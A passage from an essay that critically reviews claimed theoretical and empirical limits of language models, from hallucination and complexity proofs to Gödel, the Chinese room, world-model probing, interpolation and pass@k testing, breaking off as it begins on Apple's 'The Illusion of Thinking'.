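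A better defence might be that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour really is unlearnable. But people usually need pen and paper for this. Learning may be much easier if the data include their written working, and the task can become unreasonable without it. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so doesn't show that it can't be human-like.

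Real engineers have messier data than Dr. Ingenia, and van Rooij and colleagues say this makes the engineers' problem harder. But real engineers don't need a method that copes with every possible distribution, as Dr. Ingenia does, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum difficulty for the real task.

The paper's claim that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard is also hard to accept. Language models predict the next token of human text far better than choosing at random from tens of thousands of tokens. Text is only part of human behaviour, but the theorem, like those about single passes, is about what happens as inputs get longer and longer, so it can't show that a system fails at any particular length.

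Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. To repair their proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, are easy to train on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A method with the right bias might learn human behaviour even if a blind search could not.

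### Did evolution solve the same problem?

In his classification of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP.

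But another possibility follows from his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the case that actually arose. Evolution solved one case, which is no more evidence about whether P = NP than solving one large SAT puzzle would be.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that an exponentially unlikely event might have happened through a selection effect. Even if intelligent life were extremely rare, anyone who asked about it would live on a planet where it had appeared. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that producing minds is easy.

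Evolution produced human behaviour by testing organisms in their environments over billions of years, not by learning from a record of that behaviour, so its success doesn't show that training on data would work. Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. However, they start with brains shaped by evolution, and they can act and see how others respond. Their success shows that a learner with a suitable bias and the chance to interact can learn human behaviour, but not that engineers know how to build such a learner.

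### Is hallucination inevitable?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Xu and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the proof, which uses a technique called diagonalisation.

We can number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. We can then define a "truth" that disagrees with model 0 on question 0, with model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal.

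| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Adding a second model to check the first one's answers doesn't help, because the pair is also a computable system and can go on the list.

The list can't include every possible model. If a program could list all the programs that always give an answer, the "truth" would be one of those programs, yet it would differ from every program on the list. The theorem therefore covers narrower classes, such as all programs that run in polynomial time. This class still includes ordinary language models.

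The problem is that the proof defines "truth" to contradict each model. If question 0 is whether Paris is the capital of France and model 0 answers yes, the right answer is defined as no. This shows that for any such list of models, one can invent a set of answers that none of them matches. It doesn't show that every model must be wrong about the actual world, whose facts don't depend on the models' answers. If a person's answers were added to the list, the person would also "hallucinate". Answering "I don't know" doesn't avoid this, because the proof counts it as wrong.

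The theorem therefore implies nothing about error rates in use, because a model that gets one question wrong among infinitely many may never make a mistake in practice. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof contains an error. For question k, it contradicts the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof again contradicts each model only once. The proof would work if it went through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which repeats each model infinitely often. Even then, the failures could be rare. A model that failed only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make seven mistakes in the first million.

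Another of Mohsin and colleagues' arguments uses the halting problem instead of an invented truth. No algorithm can solve this problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a model always answers yes or no and is wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the correct answers for those programs in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

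Here, a system can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know." It could run the program for a million steps, answer yes if the program stops, answer no if it recognises an obvious endless loop, and otherwise decline to answer. This would leave many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues are right that declining reveals incompleteness, but incompleteness isn't hallucination. People can't answer all these questions either. For example, a program could check every even number above 2 and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether it would ever stop.

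Mohsin and colleagues add that users naturally ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will finish. The halting problem is undecidable for programs in general, but many of the loops people write are easy to analyse.

### Errors that follow from statistics and grading

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), offer an explanation that does predict a minimum error rate. It applies first to base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't had further training. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen that birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They base this on a standard statistical method that uses the share of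 things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

Further training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can then only gain. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure:

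| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in both columns. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not inevitable for a system that can decline to answer. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would be of limited use, so in practice developers need to know how many useful answers they must give up to reach a given error rate. Mohsin and colleagues also list this kind of grading as a cause of hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that no change in training could remove the problem.

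They offer two statistical arguments of their own. One is that a model of limited size can't store every possible pattern. This is true even for very short questions. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹³ possible strings of 44 bits, which is less than six characters of ordinary text, so a table with an arbitrary yes or no for each string wouldn't fit in the model. But most such tables are random, and useful functions usually have structure. A short program can add two 22-bit numbers, though a table of all the sums would have about 1.8 × 10¹³ entries.

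Their other argument concerns m arbitrary yes-or-no facts. To keep the error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, they say, a model needs a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to

(m/ε²) × log(m/δ)

Multiplying the number of examples required by 1/ε², where ε is the error rate, is far too pessimistic if the examples are correct. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that factor is 10,000. It makes sense if the training data contain contradictory answers, but not if each fact always appears with the same answer. In that case, a learner that draws from m facts at random will have seen all of them, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about m × ln(m/δ) draws, and can then answer every question correctly.

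The remaining limits in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concern long texts, reasoning, searching for documents and combining text with images. Some of these are much less fundamental than the title suggests. For example, Mohsin and colleagues partly attribute poor performance on long texts to too little training on distant positions, which developers can change.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible way of labelling them. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The other two labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Its average accuracy over the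 four cases is 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

The result holds for any learning method and any number of inputs, as long as the average weights every possible labelling of them equally. But almost all of those labellings are random noise. The blogger segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, points out that the theorem would matter in practice only if the problems people want to solve were drawn at random from all possible problems. They aren't, and they often resemble each other, so a method that works on one often works on others. Segyges applies the same criticism to van Rooij and colleagues' proof.

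The theorem does show that a learner needs some inductive bias to generalise. As Guerzhoy puts it, whether induction works is a contingent fact about our universe, so an argument that it must fail needs evidence about our universe. The theorem also applies to people, who would do no better than chance on patternless labels.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that no system is generally intelligent under every possible mixture of tasks. Someone free to choose the mixture can include only the task that the system does worst, so its lowest average score over all mixtures equals its score on that task. A system that scores 95 per cent on each of 99 tasks and zero on the last averages about 94 per cent if all the tasks count equally, but zero if only the last one counts. The proof is correct, and no human would pass such a test either. It is useful because it shows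 that any claim that a machine has or lacks general intelligence must specify how much each task counts.

### Gödel's theorem and human minds

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that no computer program can match the human mind. They use a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for proving statements from them. For any consistent formal system F that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove it. Because F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue that human mathematicians can see that G is true, so they can do something F cannot, and that the same reasoning works for every such system.

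The standard reply is that mathematicians can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. A system that captured everything a human mathematician would accept would be very complicated, and nobody knows whether it would be consistent. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had built his theory of arithmetic.

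The argument therefore works only if people are free of contradictions and know that they are. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried about such assumptions. It offers a different theorem meant to apply to human thinking without them. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to language models but concedes that humans have the same limit if their reasoning is a finite formal system. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people.

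Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a language model can write a sentence without proving it. It can write the Gödel sentence G and explain why G is probably true, as a mathematician would, though both can be wrong.

Guerzhoy notes that Penrose also proposes that the mind may carry out some process that no Turing machine can match. If so, ordinary computers would have a limit that humans don't. But support for this proposal would have to come from evidence about how brains work, because Gödel's theorem can't provide it.

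### Must a machine model the brain exactly?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems that human-level AI is impossible. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, human-level AI would require a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system. The argument holds that these form a complex system, whose behaviour depends on a long history and doesn't settle into stable averages, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough. For the same reason, Landgrebe and Smith say of language that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

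Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, objects that this shows at most a practical limit of current methods. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, but they don't show that no other type can exist, which they would need to do to prove impossibility. Rapaport adds that Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main sources on complex systems, describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible.

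He also questions whether AI needs to emulate the brain at all. An emulation reproduces how a system works inside, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. A calculator does the same sums as a schoolchild without copying what happens in the child's head. There is also no single human brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine would only have to perform somewhere within it.

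Exact prediction isn't necessary either. By Landgrebe and Smith's own account, people are complex systems living among other complex systems, and they get by with imperfect predictions. Nobody can predict what a friend will say in an hour's conversation, but people still have conversations. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars would cause fewer serious accidents overall.

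Their point about training data does support a narrower worry. Human behaviour changes, so a model trained on past conversations may do badly in situations unlike any in its data. How badly depends on the model and the situation, and researchers can find out only by testing the model.

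## Do arguments from meaning, symbols and world models limit what a model can do?

Many critics of language models argue, without relying on proofs, that a system trained on text lacks something essential to thought, such as meaning, structured symbols or a model of the world. Some of these arguments predict failures that a test could detect, so a model that passes the test refutes them. Others concern whether a model truly understands. They allow that it might pass every test without understanding anything, so they can't show that it is unable to do a task.

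### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but he has rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. Without knowing it, he is receiving a story and questions about it, and handing out the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. He concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

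A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that a second system inside the man would understand Chinese even though he didn't. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers show understanding.

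Searle's Chinese Room argument sets no limit on performance, even if it is correct, because it starts by assuming that a program can answer questions as well as a native speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion is that programming may make a computer appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, uses this kind of argument to explain the errors of AI systems, such as crashes by self-driving cars. He attributes them to computation's inability to understand anything. But the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese either, and he makes no more mistakes than a native speaker, so a lack of understanding can't be enough to explain the crashes. Bishop would need to identify something that the car's program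 lacks and the program in the room has.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a language model "cannot in principle" learn meaning, and they also predict failures. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a language model can't learn this relation because its training text contains only the expressions, which they call form.

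In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can make small talk with A. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar conversations, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words to real objects.

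Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help the octopus in their thought experiment, because people keep finding new things to say and, without learning meaning, it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning. But a network can also learn a rule that covers cases it has never seen, as Nanda and colleagues' small transformer did with modular addition.

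Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four contained a wrong answer (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

OpenAI published its GPT-3 results a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. The largest GPT-3 model had more than 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller had tried, but it was still trained to predict text. With a few examples in the prompt, it solved all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and most of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain the score.

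Guerzhoy also cites Lee and colleagues, who trained small transformers from scratch on text consisting of sums. When the digits of the answer were in reverse order, these networks learned three-digit addition almost perfectly from a few thousand examples, although they had never encountered three of anything. They did not learn to add numbers longer than those in training, but that limit does not bear on Bender and Koller's prediction, which was about three plus five.

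Bender and Koller could reply that these models add without knowing what "three" means. In that case, neither correct sums nor GPT-2's wrong ones are evidence about whether a model has learned meaning. They make a similar argument about systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This preserves their claim about meaning, but the claim then no longer implies a limit on how well a model can perform.

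Another of their thought experiments is about a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen one run. They argue that it couldn't work out what a program would output. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. If a test says that add(3, 5) should equal 8, a model that predicts the 8 by working out what the function does will have a lower loss than one that guesses. Ordinary training therefore rewards it for learning what programs do.

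The remaining argument is narrower and concerns reference. If a model is trained only on text, nothing in its training directly links the word "coconut" to the object. Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems that also learn from other sources, such as photographs paired with text or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers now train most leading chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so Bender and Koller's claim, as stated, doesn't cover these chatbots.

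Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn a language from television alone. Dutch children who watched German programmes, for example, didn't learn German. This is evidence about how children learn, but a system that learns from far more text may not need the extra help that children need.

### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the structure of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A system that manipulates symbols has this property automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, whereas a neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that someone could wire a network to behave systematically, but said that it would merely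 be implementing a symbol system.

Their argument was about which theory explains human thought, and it doesn't imply that a network can't behave systematically. But later researchers predicted from it that trained networks would fail to use familiar words in new combinations. In 2018 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks that had learned to carry out "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed at "jump twice".

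In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could pass a similar test after a different kind of training. They first tested 25 people on an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others were functions, so if "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" might mean three red circles. The participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new phrases, some of which required longer answers than any in the examples. Their answers followed the rules 80.7 per cent of the time.

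The transformer had about 1.4 million parameters and no built-in symbolic rules. Lake and Baroni trained it on a stream of small problems, each with its own meanings for the words, so memorising what "dax" meant in one problem did not help with the next. It had to work out the meanings from the examples in each problem and combine them. When Lake and Baroni sampled its answers to the test the people had taken, 82.4 per cent followed the rules. They had deliberately included human-like mistakes in its training, and it did better when they took its most probable answer each time than when they sampled.

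The experiment refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols can't generalise systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why systematicity is unavoidable in people, and the experiment doesn't fully answer them, because the network acquired it only from training designed to produce it. The network also got everything wrong on one standard benchmark that required longer outputs than in training, and on sentences with new and more complex structures in another.

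### Does predicting text produce a world model?

LeCun argues that predicting text doesn't give a model a usable picture of how the world works. Researchers have tested a small version of this claim with board games, because they know the true state of the board after every move and can look for it inside the network.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network, on the moves from about 20 million randomly generated Othello games. After training, only about 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares.

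A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output matched a different board. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. These interventions are stronger evidence than the probes alone, though Krakauer and colleagues remain unconvinced. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models of different designs and found similar board representations in them.

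Such a model can be very incomplete. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their directions contained many streets that don't exist, some passing over others. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

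In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fitted its predicted forces changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In the same study, networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting the next move didn't require telling those boards apart.

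These experiments refute the claim that training on sequences can't produce any model of what produced them. They also support a weaker version of LeCun's worry, because a network can predict very well using a model that fails when conditions change. They all use small networks and artificial or narrow data, so they don't show how completely a frontier model represents the world. The taxi experiment suggests testing this by changing the conditions after training and measuring how much performance falls.

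### Learning causes from text

In a related argument about causes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl says that observing what usually happens together is not enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened. Bishop quotes him as saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting".

Suppose a record covers thousands of days, a barometer indicated a storm on half of them, and storms came on exactly those days. The record alone isn't enough to tell whether the barometer controls the weather or the weather controls the barometer. If someone now pushes the needle to "storm", the probability of a storm is 1 in the first case and still 1/2 in the second. Without extra assumptions, no learning method could tell which is right from data of this kind, however much it had.

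This is a real limit, but it applies to the data in the example, not to text in general. People write about experiments, repairs and accidents. A sentence such as "I moved the barometer's needle and the sky stayed clear" reports an intervention, and a model can learn from it without intervening itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate others' experiments. When the agents could intervene themselves during testing, they worked out causal relationships that had not appeared in their training.

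Guerzhoy classes Pearl's argument, like LeCun's, as a claim about learnability. Whether text supplies the missing knowledge depends on the subject. A skill that people rarely describe may be hard to learn from text, but the effect of moving a barometer needle should be easy to learn.

### Do networks only interpolate?

Another common claim is that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they handle a new case by its similarity to training examples. Bishop quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes a deep learning model as a chain of continuous geometric transformations that needs a dense sample of examples to learn from. Chollet concludes that most programs can't be expressed or learned this way.

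Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested the claim on a task where relying on similarity gives the wrong answer. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form only eight patterns, and Gray hid the result of one by never scoring the network's predictions where that pattern occurred.

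If the hidden pattern is 110, the right answer is 0. The table shows the seven patterns that the network can learn from directly.

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

All three of the most similar patterns have the wrong result. Suppose we add up the weights of the patterns that have each result, giving a pattern a weight of 1 if one cell differs, 0.5 if two differ and 0.25 if all three do. The wrong result totals 3.25 and the right one 1.5. Gray proves that no weighting can give the right result the higher total if it gives more similar patterns at least as much weight as less similar ones, and that several standard statistical methods fail for the same reason.

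A two-layer transformer could still find the answer, because Gray trained it to predict four consecutive steps. A wrong guess for the hidden pattern spoils the neighbouring cells' predictions at the next step, and some of those are marked. Gray used a separate program to confirm that two steps are enough to determine the missing result.

After 50 passes through the data, the network had learned the hidden result in only 8 of 80 runs. For the patterns that had initially failed, training for 220 passes led to success in 47 of 60 runs. A more complicated rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, was easier to learn because the other 24 supplied more evidence. The network succeeded in all ten runs on that rule, with an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent on the hidden patterns. When it predicted only one step at a time, it succeeded in none, and its accuracy of 63.1 per cent was about what it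 would have got by always giving the most common answer.

The successful runs depended on feeding the network's probabilities from each step into the next, which is not how developers normally train language models. Gray therefore ran a second experiment with ordinary next-token training. A transformer had to identify which two operations had produced a result, and one pair of operations never appeared together in training. On four such pairs that Gray analysed in detail, the transformer's average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 per cent, while the similarity-based methods scored between 0 and 18 per cent. However, each operation had appeared in other pairs during training, and there is no proof that interpolation must fail on this task.

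Gray acknowledges that the proof covers only the odd-or-even rule, that both tasks are small and artificial, and that some runs learned a different rule that also fit the visible data. The experiment shows that a transformer can go beyond similarity, but not that any large language model does so or that ordinary text contains enough indirect evidence.

A defender of the interpolation claim could answer that the network interpolates between its own internal representations. A simple statistical method could indeed read off the hidden result with at least 94 per cent accuracy after the transformer's layers had processed the cells. But if interpolation can include first computing a representation in which the right answer is close to the right examples, the claim that a network only interpolates no longer rules out any particular task.

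### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects to language models partly because they can learn too much. He holds that children learn quickly because an innate universal grammar restricts the languages they consider. For example, all human languages build sentences from nested phrases, and none has a rule that places a word by counting three words along. In a 2023 article in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If this is right, the models are poor theories of how people learn language.

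Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training copies of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, such as ones with the words shuffled or partly reversed. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, and the researchers concluded that a language model can favour human-like languages without an innate grammar.

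Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, such as reversing every sentence, swapping its first and third tokens, or moving a marker from just after each verb to three tokens later. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Differences between languages were also much larger than differences between a language and its altered versions. For instance, Russian and all its variants were harder than English and all its variants.

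The results varied with the type of change. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring tokens throughout a sentence, the real language was easier for GPT-2 in eight of nine cases. When they reversed whole sentences or swapped only the first and third tokens, it was easier in just two of nine. GPT-2 therefore seems to have consistent preferences, but they don't match linguists' distinction between possible and impossible languages.

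In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that even Kallini and colleagues' results support Chomsky. The hardest impossible language in Kallini's study put words in random order, which leaves no word order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many arbitrary orders at once. Any learner would find both difficult. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English. Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need vastly more text than children do, as one would expect if the models lack a human-like innate bias.

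The disagreement may partly come from differences in tokeniser, amount of text and training settings between Ziv and colleagues' experiments and those of Kallini and colleagues. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a good measure of how naturally a model learns human language shouldn't be so sensitive to them. Both groups tested GPT-2, which was already several years old, so larger models might behave differently.

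Even if Chomsky is right that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, that would not limit what they can do with real languages. A model that learns backwards Italian as easily as Italian has still learned Italian. The experiments are evidence about whether it learned Italian the way a child does, and about how much text it needed.

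## What does a failed test show?

Many claims that language models cannot do something rest on tests that the models available at the time failed. One valid success proves a capability, but a failure shows only that a particular model failed with a particular prompt, budget and harness.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have the same difficulty. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies their solution to machines. It uses Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested.

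Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. Psychologists therefore tested infants with puppet shows in which some objects floated without support. The infants stared longer at those objects, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence about whether chimpanzees can learn language than their failure to speak. Testing this way also answers the worry that a model's defenders can excuse any failure as a matter of performance, because they have to say what the obstacle is, and then someone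 can remove it and test again.

Firestone suggests giving machines the constraints people face, giving people the constraints machines face, or adapting the task to each. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels even if the image is meaningless noise, so in a fair comparison people would have to choose from the same list.

Testers sometimes give people help that they don't give to models. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf regard overlooking this disadvantage as a bias in favour of humans. Andrew Lampinen studied tests that used nested sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer near the gates feeds bark", in which "feeds" must agree with "farmer" and "bark" with "dogs". Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handle these sentences less reliably than people do, but only the people had received instructions and practice.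 When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less help than the people had received, the models outperformed the people. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

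### How many failures are enough?

Suppose that a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this is still at least 5 per cent is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model fails n times and never succeeds, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/n.

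| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% rate would have succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 25 | 11% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

A model with a success rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. Even a million failures with one prompt would not show how the model would do with a different prompt, because any flaw in the first prompt affects every attempt.

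Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single question it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and a benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its questions.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models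 could already produce the successful reasoning, and that training had only made it more likely.

A hypothetical example shows how the ranking of two models can reverse when they get more attempts per question. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any given question on each attempt. After training, it always solves 60 per cent of the questions and never solves the rest. If one successful attempt is enough to count a question as solved, the trained model scores 60 per cent however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 5 per cent with one attempt, about 60 per cent with 18, and about 99 per cent with 100.

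A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. In AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing at random would give a pass@1,000 of 63 per cent. This is less of a problem for the programming results, because a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum. Ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on a problem that the model never solves. A curriculum can start with easier problems, and what the model learns from those may help it solve the harder ones. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can add new ways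 of reasoning. The limit they describe therefore applies to one training method, and other training might overcome it.

Whether training "adds" an ability also depends on the success rate that the claim requires. A model that improves from 0.1 to 90 per cent can now solve the problem reliably, but it could already solve it occasionally. Occasional successes are useful to someone who can check answers easily, such as a mathematician with proof-checking software, but of little use to someone who has to trust the first answer.

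### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), a widely discussed study of reasoning models' failures. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could gradually increase.

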